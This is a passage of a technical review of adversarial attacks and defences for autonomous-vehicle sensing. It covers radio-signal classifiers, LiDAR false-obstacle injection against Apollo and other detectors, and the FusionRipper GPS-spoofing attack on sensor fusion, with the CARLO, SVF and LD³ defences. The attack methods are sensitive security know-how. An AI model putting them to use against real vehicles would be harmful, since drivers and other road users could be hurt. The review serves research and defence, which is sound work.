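A moving car would probably be even harder to attack. At 5 GHz the wavelength is six centimetres, and a car at 108 km/h covers that distance in two milliseconds. A roadside attacker might have to update the channel estimate hundreds of times a second. Kim and colleagues did not simulate a moving receiver.

### Transmitters, real radios and protocols

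Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, used recorded signals from 500 Wi-Fi devices and position broadcasts from 500 aircraft. They simulated the attacker's channel and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the neural networks. Their Wi-Fi fingerprinting model identified the right device 40% of the time overall, and about 70% of the time for the ten devices it recognised best. An attack that added interference cut accuracy to 20% for some of these ten devices. The same method reduced a modulation classifier's accuracy from 60% to about 20%, or to about 30% when the simulated channel distorted the attack.

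The team also tried impersonation, in which the attacker filtered its own signal so that the network would mistake it for another device's. The attacker successfully imitated three of the better-recognised devices in 28%, 35% and 62% of attempts, but could not imitate the devices that the network already recognised poorly.

Sandler and colleagues transmitted perturbed signals between two real radios. A modern radio may handle ten million samples a second, so computing a separate perturbation for each signal was too slow. Instead, they prepared universal perturbations in advance, along with versions for each type of modulation, so that the radio only had to add a stored pattern to the signal. They had to include random phase shifts in the computation to make the patterns work over a real channel.

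The radios were between 4 and 16 feet apart. Over that range the signal weakened by 11.8 dB, but the classifier's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, with or without the attack. The attack was only slightly less effective when a separate, unsynchronised radio transmitted the perturbation. This is the best evidence that such attacks can work outside a simulation. However, the experiment synchronised the two radios' clocks with a cable, which a roadside attacker would not have. The cable removed the frequency error that had weakened the attack in Flowers and colleagues' simulation.

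Zhang and colleagues tested protocol classifiers on simulated Wi-Fi, 4G and 5G signals. Without an attack, their networks identified the protocol 91% to 97% of the time. They attacked one of the 91% networks with perturbations more than 10 dB below the signal. The fast gradient sign method reduced its accuracy to 12.8%, and a method that searches step by step for the smallest change that causes an error reduced it to 8.1%. Both results are well below the 33% expected from guessing among three protocols, so the attacks were steering the network towards wrong answers. The most accurate network, at 97%, was also the most vulnerable to stronger perturbations. Each protocol appeared in only one configuration, so signals in real shared bands would probably be harder to classify even without an attacker.

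The attacks were more effective when the attacker knew more about the network. An attacker who knew the network's design but not its trained weights reduced accuracy to 19.7% with the fast gradient sign method, while one who knew nothing about the design reduced it only to 48.4%. Timing also mattered because each perturbation was specific to one signal. A shift of one sample weakened the attack considerably. On the 2016 modulation dataset, a weak perturbation more than ten samples out of step did no more harm than ordinary noise.

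### Could a vehicle miss a command?

These attacks could make a car miss commands and warnings only if its receiver uses the classifier's label to decide how to handle a signal. The receiver could then process a mislabeled signal wrongly or reject it, losing the message.

A standard V2X receiver decodes messages without a classifier, so an adversarial perturbation acts only as weak interference. When Sandler and colleagues transmitted messages with a perturbation 14 dB below the signal, the share of wrong bits was less than one percentage point higher than with noise of the same power. In Flowers and colleagues' simulation, a much stronger perturbation brought a classifier's recognition of BPSK close to zero with no noticeable effect on bit errors, provided that reception was good. A sender hiding from an eavesdropper wants the classifier to fail and the message to get through.

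The label a neural network gives a waveform also doesn't affect the digital signature on a V2X message, which remains valid as long as the receiver decodes every bit correctly. A transmitter that imitates a trusted car's radio fingerprint still doesn't have the private key needed to sign messages as that car.

The argument could hold for other designs. Suppose a car discarded every message whose sender its fingerprinting model failed to recognise. With the figures for Restuccia and colleagues' best-recognised devices, the car would reject 30% of genuine messages normally and 80% under attack. If each rejection were independent, the chance of losing all ten position messages sent in one second would rise from about six in a million to 11%. Real errors would tend to cluster, so both figures could be higher. But a model that rejects 30% of genuine messages even from these devices would be a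 poor filter without any attack, and a sensible designer would use it only to flag messages as suspicious.

An interference detector could cause a similar loss if a false alarm made the car abandon a working channel. The risk is more direct in experimental radios that decode messages with a neural network. According to Kim and colleagues, Sadeghi and Larsson also attacked such a system and increased the share of data blocks it decoded wrongly.

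None of these experiments involved a vehicle or a V2X message. Sandler and colleagues used two radios less than five metres apart, and the other teams used simulations or recordings. Jiménez and colleagues tested commercial V2X units but did not attack a classifier. The missed command is therefore plausible if a classifier controls reception, but these studies don't demonstrate it on a road. An attacker within radio range could also jam the channel, which takes more power and is easier to notice but works on any receiver.

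### Defences

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which adds perturbed signals with the correct labels to the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked only when the training perturbations were about as strong as the attacker's. If the strengths differed greatly, the retrained network could do worse than the original.

They therefore split the defence into two steps. One network estimates the strength of the perturbation, choosing from four levels including zero, and then passes the signal to a classifier trained for that level. The estimate was correct 72% of the time and within one level 97% of the time. Against the strongest perturbations tested, classification accuracy rose from about 10% to about 60%. On strong signals without an attack, accuracy was about 76%, slightly below the original network's.

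This improvement depended on anticipating the type of attack. When the defence was trained with the fast gradient sign method and then attacked with the step-by-step search, accuracy rose by only 8 percentage points. Training with the step-by-step search raised accuracy to 57%. The attacker in these tests also seems to have stolen the network as it was before retraining. An attacker who computed perturbations against the retrained classifiers might do better.

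Sahay, Brinton and Love proposed combining several networks in an ensemble. Some networks read the I/Q samples over time and others read the signal's frequencies, because a perturbation designed for one form may not work on the other. They reported high accuracy with four types of modulation. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the ensemble with six networks and tested it on all 11 types, its accuracy was nearly 50% on strong signals under a weak attack. Zhang's own two-step defence exceeded 60% in the same test, though the ensemble did better on noisier signals. The conversion to frequencies is a fixed mathematical operation, so an attacker who knows about the ensemble can account for it when computing the perturbation.

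Flowers and colleagues suggested exploiting the attack's sensitivity to timing and frequency. A receiver could classify several slightly shifted versions of the same signal and treat disagreement between the results as a warning. This takes more computation, and a universal perturbation that survives time shifts would be harder to catch this way.

Randomised smoothing is different because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The receiver makes many copies of a signal, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how large a perturbation this vote is certain to withstand:

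R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. The probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label is p_A, and p_B is the probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The radius R limits the length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

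R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

No perturbation shorter than 0.64 can change the result of the vote. The perturbation in the linear example changed 256 values by 0.05 each, so its length is √256 × 0.05 = 0.8, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. Adding more noise would increase R if the probabilities stayed the same, but they usually don't. If the signal's values are around 0.5, noise with σ = 0.5 is as strong as the signal, and a classifier would be unlikely to give the same answer 90% of the time.

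Kim and colleagues applied the method to the 2016 network with far less noise, σ = 0.001. Adding this noise only to the training signals made the classifier more accurate at every attack strength they tested. They then classified 20 noisy copies of each received signal and took a vote. In one example, the attacker had made a QAM64 signal look like QAM16. The vote was 14 to 6 for QAM64, too close for 95% confidence, so the classifier gave no answer. In another, the attacker had disguised QAM64 as a different scheme, and all 20 copies were classified as QAM64.

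With so little noise, even a unanimous vote guarantees resistance only to very small perturbations. If all 20 votes agree, p_A is at least 0.86 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.0011 under the formula. One of the weaker perturbations that Zhang and colleagues used on the same dataset changed each value by 0.001, for a total length of 0.016. If both teams kept the data at its original scale, that length is about 15 times the guaranteed radius. The smoothed classifier may still resist such an attack, as it did in Kim and colleagues' unanimous example, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

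Zhang and colleagues doubt that such guarantees suit radio, because it is hard to set a meaningful limit on the attacker's perturbation. Changes to a photograph have to be invisible to people, but a radio attacker can transmit with more power or move closer to the receiver. The attacker is constrained mainly because a strong enough perturbation starts to look like ordinary jamming.

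## Fooling neural networks that detect objects in LiDAR data, 2019–2020

In 2017 Shin and colleagues could place ten false points in a LiDAR scan, but they had no object-recognition software to try them on. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested false points on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They tried to make Apollo detect a fake obstacle about five metres ahead of the car, close enough to force an immediate reaction, but their first attempts all failed.

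### Why replayed points failed

The team first repeated the 2017 attack on the same sensor, the 16-layer Velodyne VLP-16. Better equipment raised the number of false points to about 100, of which about 60 appeared reliably. Because they did this indoors, they simulated a road by inserting the false points into LiDAR recordings that Baidu had made on streets in Sunnyvale, California. They then ran Apollo's perception software on the altered recordings.

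The researchers first replayed the false points unchanged, including some from the 2017 experiments. Next they tried the points at 100 different angles around the car. Finally they generated 100 random shapes of 160 points each, four to six metres away. Apollo did not report an obstacle in any of these tests. The random shapes had more points than the spoofer could reliably produce, so a shortage of points was not the only reason the tests failed.

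Cao and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the false points covered only 8° horizontally, which at seven metres is about one metre, or roughly half the width of a car.

The second reason is the small number of vertical angles. The Sunnyvale recordings came from a 64-layer LiDAR, which scans all its layers in about the same time as a 16-layer one. If the attacker's laser can only just keep up with 16 layers, it can therefore produce points at no more than 16 vertical angles on the 64-layer sensor. A real car seven metres ahead returns far more points over a much wider angle.

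### What Apollo's network receives

Apollo's software first uses a map to discard points that lie off the road. It then divides the area around the car, seen from above, into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and summarises each cell in eight numbers. These include the number of points, their mean and maximum height, and how brightly they reflected the laser.

Suppose a cell contains eight points from the road surface, at height zero, and the attacker adds two points at a height of 1.5 metres. The cell now has ten points, a maximum height of 1.5 metres and a mean height of

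(8 × 0 + 2 × 1.5)/10 = 0.3 metres

The network cannot determine from these numbers that eight of the ten points lie flat on the road. Real ground points can therefore enlarge a false obstacle. In one successful attack with 20 false points, Apollo detected an obstacle of 283 points, 263 of which were real reflections from the ground. Cao and colleagues recommended filtering out ground points before this step, or giving the network more information about height.

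For each cell, the network outputs several scores. One, which Apollo calls "objectness", is the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle. Another, "positiveness", is the network's confidence in the detection. The software groups cells with an objectness above 0.5 and keeps a group if its average positiveness is above 0.1. An attack therefore has to raise both scores.

### Searching for a pattern that works

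Cao and colleagues turned the attack into an optimisation problem, in which a computer searches for the false points that the network is most likely to accept:

minimise L(x ⊕ t′), where t′ = Φ(T′) and T′ ∈ A

T′ is a set of false points, and Φ is Apollo's pre-processing, which turns them into a grid of cell summaries, t′. The grid for the real scene is x. The symbol ⊕ merges the two grids as in the example above, adding counts and combining mean heights in proportion. L measures how far the network is from detecting an obstacle at the chosen place.

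The attack is constrained to the set A, which contains the patterns that the spoofer can produce. These depend on what a laser can do to a particular sensor, whereas attacks on radio classifiers limit the power of the perturbation. The team built A from false points they had recorded from the real VLP-16, in sets of 20, 40 and 60. The search could not place points individually and had only three numbers to adjust, which rotated a whole set around the sensor, moved it nearer or further away and stretched its height.

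The team defined L using the two scores that Apollo checks:

L = Σ w·(1 − o·p)

Here o is a cell's objectness, p is its positiveness, and w is a weight that is largest where the attacker wants the obstacle. A cell contributes 0.99w to L when both scores are 0.1, but only 0.28w when o is 0.9 and p is 0.8. To compute how L changes with each adjustment, the attacker needs the network's parameters and the code around it, so this is a white-box attack.

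An ordinary gradient search, which repeatedly adjusts the pattern in whichever direction lowers L, often got stuck. L fluctuated with small movements of the pattern and hardly changed with large ones, so neither step size led reliably to a good solution. The team therefore started the search from many positions spread over the target area. This raised the average success rate across the three set sizes from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, the attack succeeded about 75% of the time.

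The team measured these rates on 300 frames from one 30-second recording, which cover little variety in roads and traffic. Still, the failed replays provide a baseline, which shows that the attack succeeded because of the optimisation. Apollo labelled every false obstacle a vehicle, although the team had not aimed for any particular type.

A spoofer on a real road would also have to work as the scene changes. The team took a 60-point pattern that had worked on one frame and inserted it into the next 15 frames, about 1.5 seconds of driving. It still succeeded more than 75% of the time on average. They also recorded the false points five more times to include the spoofer's natural variation, then applied the same adjustments. With 60 points, this attack succeeded 90% of the time.

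### Simulated braking and a blocked junction

The team fed series of successful false point clouds into Apollo's driving simulator to find out how the software would react. In one test, Apollo decided to stop for the false obstacle, and the car slowed from 43 km/h to zero within a second. This deceleration, about 12 m/s², is harder than most cars can brake. The simulator has no model of the car's physics and assumes that the car does exactly what the software plans, so the result shows that Apollo decided to brake as hard as possible, but not how quickly a real car would stop.

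In the other test, the false obstacle appeared while the car was waiting at a red light, and the car stayed there after the light turned green. Apollo can steer around a stationary obstacle, but by default it needs at least 15 metres to do so. A stationary car is also easier to aim at.

Cao and colleagues acknowledged that these results did not demonstrate an attack on a real road. They had not aimed a laser at a moving car, and they had tested only Apollo's LiDAR perception, with no camera data to check it against. They still expected other LiDAR networks to be vulnerable to similar patterns.

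### Why a few points can pass for a car

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020), by an overlapping team, tested this expectation on a newer version of Apollo and two other widely used detectors: PointPillars, which divides space into vertical columns, and PointRCNN, which processes the points directly. None of the 20 optimised patterns that fooled the new Apollo network worked on the other two. Simple replay had become quite effective against the new Apollo but did poorly against the others.

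Sun and colleagues also examined why the original attack worked. In KITTI, a public dataset of driving recordings, a car a few metres ahead has about 2,000 points and spans about 15° horizontally, but Apollo had accepted 60 points spanning 8° as a vehicle.

Real cars can have very few points for two reasons. Another vehicle may hide most of the car, or the car may be far away. A LiDAR's pulses spread out at fixed angles, so doubling the distance halves the number that hit the car in each direction, horizontally and vertically. The number of points therefore falls with the square of the distance. If a car has 2,000 points at six metres, it has about

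2,000 × (6/30)² = 80

points at 30 metres. A useful detector has to recognise such cars, and it learns to do so from training data. Sun and colleagues suspected that the networks did not check whether there was a reason for the missing points.

To test this, they selected 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI and moved each car's points to an unobstructed spot five to eight metres ahead of the sensor. A real car there would return many more points. All three detectors still found every car, and their confidence scores almost always changed by less than 10%. The team then did the same with 100 cars that were originally more than 30 metres away. The detectors again found them all, with even smaller changes in confidence.

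The researchers attribute this to the networks' design. Convolutional networks respond mainly to patterns in a small neighbourhood, and a hidden car may be many metres from the vehicle that hides it. The network can learn to infer a whole car from the visible part without learning what hid the rest. Some detectors are also designed to ignore an object's position so that they can recognise the same shape anywhere.

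### An attack without knowledge of the network

The experiment also suggested a much simpler attack. The attacker copies the few LiDAR points that a hidden or distant car produces and makes them appear directly in front of the victim. One such pattern had only 38 points and spanned less than 5°, but it fooled all three detectors.

For a larger test, Sun and colleagues took 100 patterns of up to 200 points from KITTI and generated another 100 by simulating a LiDAR scan of a three-dimensional car model. They inserted these into about 15,000 KITTI point clouds. Patterns with more than 60 points fooled each of the three detectors over 80% of the time. The generated patterns worked about as well as the real ones, so an attacker doesn't need a recording of a suitable car. The attack still worked about 70% of the time when the team distorted the patterns by around ten centimetres.

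This attack is black-box only with respect to the network, because the attacker still has to predict the LiDAR's scanning pattern to put the points in the right places.

PointPillars and PointRCNN became easier to fool as training improved their detection of real cars. The team then tried a form of adversarial training by adding false cars to the training data, but this lowered the attack's success rate only from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. It also cut detection quality by more than ten percentage points for KITTI's hardest category, which includes heavily hidden cars. The networks had apparently learned to reject cars with few LiDAR points, including real ones.

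### CARLO: checking for empty space

Sun and colleagues' first defence, CARLO, leaves the detector unchanged and checks each car the detector reports. It relies on laser pulses travelling in a straight line until they hit something. If a pulse returns from a wall 20 metres away, the path between the sensor and the wall must be empty.

The more thorough of CARLO's two tests divides the detected box into cubes 25 centimetres wide. A box four metres long, two metres wide and 1.5 metres high contains 768 of them. The software traces every pulse that crosses the box and marks each cube it passes through as free. It then calculates

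f = free cubes / all cubes in the box

The near side of a real car stops most pulses before they reach the interior, so f is low. With a false car, most pulses pass through the box, so f is high. On KITTI's training data and 600 newly generated false cars, the values of f for real and false cars did not overlap. But the test took about 100 milliseconds per car, roughly as long as the detector needed for a whole scan.

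The faster test only counts points. It considers all the pulses aimed at the box and calculates the share that came back from behind it:

g = points behind the box / all points in front of, inside and behind the box

Suppose 2,000 pulses produce points in this region, and 60 of them form a false car. If the other 1,940 come from the road and buildings behind the box, then g, the share of points behind the box, is 97%. For a real car it should be close to zero. This test takes about five milliseconds, but it is less reliable because detectors don't place their boxes perfectly, and a small error can put ground points on the wrong side of the boundary.

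CARLO therefore runs the fast test first. It accepts a car if g is clearly low and rejects it if g is clearly high. It uses the slower test only on uncertain cases. CARLO took an average of 8.5 milliseconds per car.

Against the strongest version of the black-box attack, with up to 200 points, CARLO cut the success rate from over 95% to below 9.5%. Averaged over all point counts, the rate fell from about 80% to 5.5%. CARLO also reduced the success rate of Cao and colleagues' white-box attack on the newer Apollo from over 95% to below 5%. The few real cars it rejected by mistake were all at least 40 metres away. It slightly improved detection by removing some of the detectors' ordinary errors, such as a flower bed labelled as a car.

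The team also tried to defeat its own defence. Since f is the free share of the box, the team searched for false points that would make the network draw a smaller box. The search failed, but it could only move and rotate the pattern as a whole, which hardly affects the size of the box. An attacker with finer control might do better.

### SVF: adding the sensor's own view

The second defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the detector itself. It adds a front view, an image of the scene as the LiDAR scans it, in which each point's row and column depend only on its direction:

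column = arctan(y/x)/Δθ

row = arctan(z/√(x² + y²))/Δφ

Here x, y and z are the point's coordinates, with x pointing forwards and z upwards, and Δθ and Δφ are the angles between neighbouring pulses. If a van 10 metres away hides part of a car 20 metres away, their points are far apart in three dimensions but next to each other in the front view. A network using this view can learn that the van is hiding the rest of the car. Points from a real car also form a solid patch in the front view, while a false car's points are scattered among those of the background.

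Sun and colleagues rebuilt two existing networks that combined a front view with other views, and found them just as easy to fool as PointPillars. When they blanked out the front-view data, detection quality dropped only a little, so the networks had evidently learned to rely on the other views.

SVF processes the front view first so that the detector is less likely to ignore it. One network scores each point in the front view for how likely it is to belong to a vehicle. The software attaches these scores to the original points and passes both to an ordinary detector, which the team retrained to use the scores.

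SVF cut the strongest attack's success rate on PointPillars and PointRCNN from over 95% to less than 4.5%. The average success rate fell from about 80% to 2.3%, less than half the rate with CARLO. SVF also made detection slightly worse. For cars that were moderately hard to detect, average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, fell from 76.9% to 74.1% on PointPillars and from 78.6% to 76.6% on PointRCNN.

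The evidence that SVF resists white-box attacks is less direct. The team could not retrain Apollo with SVF, so they tested only whether Cao and colleagues' patterns would fool the front-view network. The network gave the false points an average score below 0.08, compared with 0.73 for real vehicles. Even patterns optimised against this network scored below 0.2.

### How the defences held up

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, rebuilt both defences and confirmed that they worked for false cars directly ahead. But for false cars 30 metres away, the attack succeeded almost as often with CARLO as without it. A real car at that distance might have only 80 points, so an attacker who can add 200 can easily match it. The false car could then appear to approach over several frames, and the vehicle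 might brake before the false car was close enough for CARLO to reject it.

They also found that an attacker could make CARLO, a defence against injected objects, discard real cars. False points behind a real car make it look as if pulses are passing through it. If the car is close and has 2,000 points, 200 false ones raise g only to about 10%. But at 50 metres the car has about 30 points, and the false ones can outnumber them. At that distance, randomly placed points made CARLO discard a real car in up to about 40% of attempts.

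CARLO also can't restore a car that the detector has missed. *You Can't See Me* (2022) reports that an attack removing all of an object's points succeeded every time against PointPillars with CARLO.

Sun and colleagues' figures may also be too optimistic for injection attacks close to the car. In *Exorcising "Wraith"*, Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested several attacks, assuming a white-box attacker with 200 points. The best earlier defence removed less than 30% of the false cars. Their own defence checks whether each part of a car has a plausible number of points for its distance, and it removed at least 70% in most cases. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) also outperformed CARLO, by checking whether points behave consistently over time.

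### The 200-point assumption

The figure of 200 points comes from Sun and colleagues' own spoofer, which could reliably produce that many on a VLP-16 within a horizontal angle of 10°. Both defences depend on this limit. The team acknowledged that an attacker with about 1,500 well-placed points could imitate a nearby car so closely that no check on the point cloud could distinguish the two. They argued that braking would be safer in that case.

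The attacks also assume that the attacker can arrange the points in a chosen pattern. Sun and colleagues produced only two carefully controlled patterns with a real laser, one of 140 points and one of 47. When the team inserted these into KITTI scenes, the success rates were 88% on Apollo, 98% on PointPillars and 75% on PointRCNN. All the other patterns in the main tests were digital. KITTI's recordings also came from a 64-layer LiDAR, while the laser experiments used a 16-layer one.

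Later studies nevertheless adopted as their standard model an attacker who can inject 200 false points. Hallyburton and colleagues noted that false points from a real laser had achieved only "mild success" in creating false objects, so many researchers simulated the spoofer instead. Sato and colleagues named the assumed ability "chosen pattern injection" and pointed out that nobody had clearly demonstrated it. When they tested it on several sensors, it worked only on the VLP-16.

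## GPS spoofing against positioning that combines several sensors, 2020–2023

By 2020, many researchers expected self-driving cars to withstand GPS spoofing because they don't rely on GPS alone, but nobody had tested whether sensor fusion, which engineers had designed for accuracy, was secure. If GPS suddenly places the car two metres to the left while the LiDAR and inertial sensors put it in the middle of its lane, the software should discount the GPS. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won et al., 2020) cites several earlier papers that expected this to defeat spoofing in practice.

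The team tested Apollo's localisation software. It combines GPS, LiDAR and inertial data with a Kalman filter, like 14 of the 18 recent fusion designs the team surveyed. Its reported error of 5.4 centimetres was the lowest among them.

Apollo's perception software detects obstacles but relies on localisation to tell whether the car is on the road. A car with a wrong position can therefore drive off the road even if it detects every obstacle correctly. The team calculated that a sideways error of 0.9 metres is enough to take a car off a local road, and 2.4 metres puts it in the oncoming lane. On a motorway, the figures are 1.9 and 2.9 metres.

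### Why fusion usually works

How much of a false GPS position gets through depends on the Kalman gain, K = P/(P + R), where P and R are the variances of the prediction and the measurement. Suppose GPS has R = 0.09 m², a typical error of 30 centimetres. If the filter is confident, with P = 0.01 m², then

K = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1

and the filter passes on a tenth of any false offset. A GPS position that is wrong by half a metre moves the estimate by five centimetres. If P has grown to 0.135 m², then

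K = 0.135/(0.135 + 0.09) = 0.6

and the same false position moves the estimate by 30 centimetres. The GPS signal is identical in both cases.

Apollo also checks for outliers. For a measurement z and a prediction x, in one dimension, it computes

χ² = (z − x)²/(P + R)

and treats the measurement as an outlier if the result is above a threshold, usually 3.84. An honest measurement exceeds this about one time in 20. With the numbers above, the confident filter accepts GPS positions up to 0.62 metres from its prediction, and the uncertain one accepts them up to 0.93 metres away. The largest false offset that passes therefore moves the confident estimate by 6 centimetres and the uncertain one by 56. Uncertainty helps the attacker twice, because the filter accepts a larger offset and also passes on a larger share of it.

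The next prediction starts from the shifted estimate. Apollo receives one GPS position and five LiDAR positions a second, so the LiDAR positions can correct the error before the next false GPS position arrives. If they removed nine-tenths of the error in the confident case, the 6-centimetre error would shrink to less than 1 centimetre. The next false GPS position would raise it to about 7 centimetres, and it would never get much larger.

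If LiDAR matching is going badly and removes only a fifth of the error, the 56 centimetres shrink to 45. The filter compares the next GPS position with a prediction that is off by that much, so a position 1.38 metres from the truth passes the check. If the filter's uncertainty stays the same, the error rises to 1.00 metre, falls to 0.80 and then rises to 1.36. As the error grows, the correct LiDAR position gets further from the prediction, and eventually the outlier check can reject it. That leaves GPS, which the attacker controls, as the only source of absolute position.

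### How often it fails

Shen and colleagues measured how far an attacker could shift Apollo's position estimate in ten seconds. They used a four-minute drive that Apollo's developers had recorded in Sunnyvale, California. At each GPS reading, a computer tested false positions up to ten metres to either side and kept the one that shifted the estimate the most.

Even this search could not produce an error of 0.9 metres in 76% of the ten-second windows. On an artificial recording without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 7.6 centimetres. The belief that fusion resists spoofing was therefore mostly right. But in 14% of the windows from the real drive, the error passed two metres. The error grew faster with each reading, and towards the end the filter rejected the LiDAR positions as outliers. The team called this the take-over effect.

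The filter's dependence on GPS was moderately correlated with high uncertainty in the filter at the start of the attack window (0.42) and low confidence in the LiDAR match (0.44). Both conditions come from ordinary sensor noise and matching errors. Engineers combine sensors because each one is noisy, but the same noise sometimes leaves the filter depending on GPS.

### FusionRipper

The computer search had access to Apollo's output at every step, but an attacker in another car cannot see the filter's uncertainty and has to infer it from how the victim drives. The team designed a two-stage attack, FusionRipper, to do this.

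The attacker follows the victim's car and at first keeps the false GPS position a small, constant distance to one side of the true one. Most of the time the car hardly reacts. If it starts drifting towards the edge of its lane, the filter that combines the sensors is probably giving GPS a high weight, and the attacker then increases the offset rapidly. The car moves in the opposite direction to the offset because its controller tries to correct the apparent error.

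The team tried this on recordings of six drives, four on local roads and two on motorways. One was the Sunnyvale drive and the others came from the public KAIST Complex Urban dataset. For the local roads, they picked the KAIST drives on which the filter was most confident, so these should have been harder to attack than most. They started an attack at every GPS reading. When attacks could last up to two minutes, at least 97% of attempts on each drive produced an error large enough to take the car off the road, and at least 91.3% produced one large enough to put it on the wrong side of it. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average.

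Simpler attacks rarely worked. On the Sunnyvale drive, random false positions succeeded in 3.7% of attempts to make the car leave the road and 0.2% of attempts to move it to the wrong side. With only one of the two stages, these rates never exceeded 14.1% and 7%.

The headline rates are somewhat optimistic because they use the best attack settings for each drive, which the team found by trying every combination on that same drive. The best settings were different for all six drives. When the team chose settings using four of the KAIST drives and tested them on the fifth, the average success rates were 84.2% and 80.7%, which are better estimates of what an attacker could expect on an unfamiliar road.

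The main tests also counted an attack as successful once the position estimate was off by the required distance, assuming that the car would move by the same amount. To check this assumption, the team ran Apollo's control software on the Sunnyvale recording and adjusted the sensor data to match its steering. The success rates fell only slightly, to 97.0% and 93.9%. In a driving simulator with all of Apollo's modules running, the car hit a road barrier in one scene and a stop sign in another.

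The team did not transmit false GPS signals or attack a real car. The KAIST drives lacked the maps that Apollo's LiDAR matching needs, so the team supplied the true positions as if the matching were perfect. This probably made the attack harder, as they argue, but only the Sunnyvale results reflect real LiDAR matching.

FusionRipper also succeeded every time against two other Kalman filters designed for general robotics. This is weak evidence that the attack works on many systems, because random false positions also caused off-road deviations with the same filters in over 95% of attempts. Even without an attack, the filters' position errors reached more than a metre. The team said it didn't know whether the systems of other companies, such as Waymo and GM, were vulnerable.

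### What the attacker has to know and sustain

The attacker sets each false position relative to the victim's true one, and so has to track a moving car precisely from another moving car. Shen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the sensors of an autonomous vehicle and that the combined error in the false position was typically about 6 centimetres. When they raised the error to about 17 centimetres, the success rates on the Sunnyvale drive fell to 84.3% and 74.2%.

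According to Zhang and colleagues, environmental noise and incomplete knowledge of the target's hardware often limit real spoofing to metre-level precision, several times worse than anything tested with FusionRipper. An error of a metre could make the small offset in the attack's first stage meaningless or trigger the outlier check.

The attacker also has to follow the car and maintain the false signal for up to two minutes without the receiver reporting unusually high uncertainty, which would increase R and lower the gain. Zhang and colleagues consider continuous spoofing the main bottleneck for this attack. Finally, the attacker needs settings that suit the victim's model of car, and finding them would take trial runs on that model.

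### Checking the position against lane markings

The 2020 study suggested using lane markings as an independent check on the car's position. A camera that detects lane lines can measure how far the car is from the middle of its lane, though not where it is in the world. Driver-assistance systems already used this measurement for steering. Apollo also had a lane detector, but used it only to calibrate its cameras.

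An overlapping team, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, turned the idea into a defence called LD³. It looks up the fused position on the car's map to get one distance from the lane centre, D_p, and takes another, D_c, from the camera. It then keeps a running total of their disagreement:

S_new = max(0, S_old + |D_p − D_c| − b)

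The tolerance b stops small differences from adding up. The team set b to 0.6 metres because the two distances never differed by more than that in normal driving, and set the alarm to trigger when S exceeded 0.1.

Suppose an attack shifts the position estimate 40 centimetres to the right. The controller responds by steering the car 40 centimetres to the left, which the camera measures. This correction doubles the difference between the two distances to 80 centimetres, so S rises to 0.2 and triggers the alarm.

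The team launched FusionRipper from 562 starting points on four KAIST drives, one of which the 2020 study had also used. Without the defence, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on each drive. This replicates the original result, although the two teams overlapped and both studies used recorded data. LD³ detected all 562 attacks before the car touched a lane line and raised no false alarms. The recordings came from normal drives, so the team had to calculate what the camera would have measured as the car drifted.

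On a night drive of about 25 kilometres, LD³ again caught every attack and raised no false alarms, across 98 attacked segments and the same 98 segments without an attack. But a system that averaged one false alarm every eight kilometres would have about a 5% chance of getting through 25 kilometres without one. A car that stops whenever the alarm goes off would need a much longer test.

LD³ stops the car when the two sources disagree, because it can't determine which one is wrong. It brakes at 4 m/s² and tries to keep the car in its lane. While braking, it combines the two sources but gives less weight to whichever has recently placed the car further from the lane centre. An attacker who wants to steer the car out of its lane has to report a large deviation, which reduces the influence of the false data.

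The weighting was essential on motorways, where the car took about seven seconds to stop. When the car braked using only the fused position, more than 75% of attacks on one motorway drive still pushed it far enough to leave the road, even though LD³ had detected them. With the weighting, every car stopped within its lane, though four crossed a line before stopping. Stopping in a motorway lane is still dangerous, so forcing a stop may be enough for an attacker.

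The team also tested LD³ on a car-sized research vehicle in a parking lot, at 2 and 4 metres per second. With LD³, the vehicle strayed 36 centimetres or less from the lane centre on average and stopped near the middle. Without it, the vehicle strayed more than two metres and the team had to stop it by remote control. The test covered the steering and braking but not the sensors, because the team added the false positions in software and took the lane position from the map instead of a camera.

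LD³ needs visible lane markings, so the software switches the check off where the map shows none, mostly at junctions. The team argues that this matters little because an attacker can't choose when the filter becomes uncertain. Only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts, or 0.8%, succeeded on a stretch without markings. However, those attacks weren't aimed at such stretches, so the figure could be higher for an attacker who knew about the defence.

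Worn markings are harder to handle, because the map may still show a line that the camera can no longer detect. If one of the two lines is missing or wrong, LD³ can use the lane width from the map. One of the drives had snow on the road. If both lines are unreadable, LD³ cannot make the comparison. Lane lines also give almost no information about position along the road, so LD³ would not detect an error in the car's estimated distance to the next junction.

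An attacker who knew the alarm thresholds could try to stay just below them. The team calculated that this would allow a deviation of up to 0.7 metres, or 1.29 metres if the attacker could exploit one of the lane detector's rare large errors. Neither is enough to reach FusionRipper's goals on these roads. The team did not test a simultaneous attack on GPS and the lane camera, which it considered impractical because someone would have to place a misleading pattern on the road in advance without knowing where the GPS attack would work.

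### Distorting the LiDAR scan through a false trajectory

A position error can also affect object detection. A LiDAR that rotates 20 times a second takes 0.05 seconds for a full scan, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in that time. The software therefore has to correct each part of the scan for the car's movement. Ignoring rotation, it computes

p′ = p + t(n)

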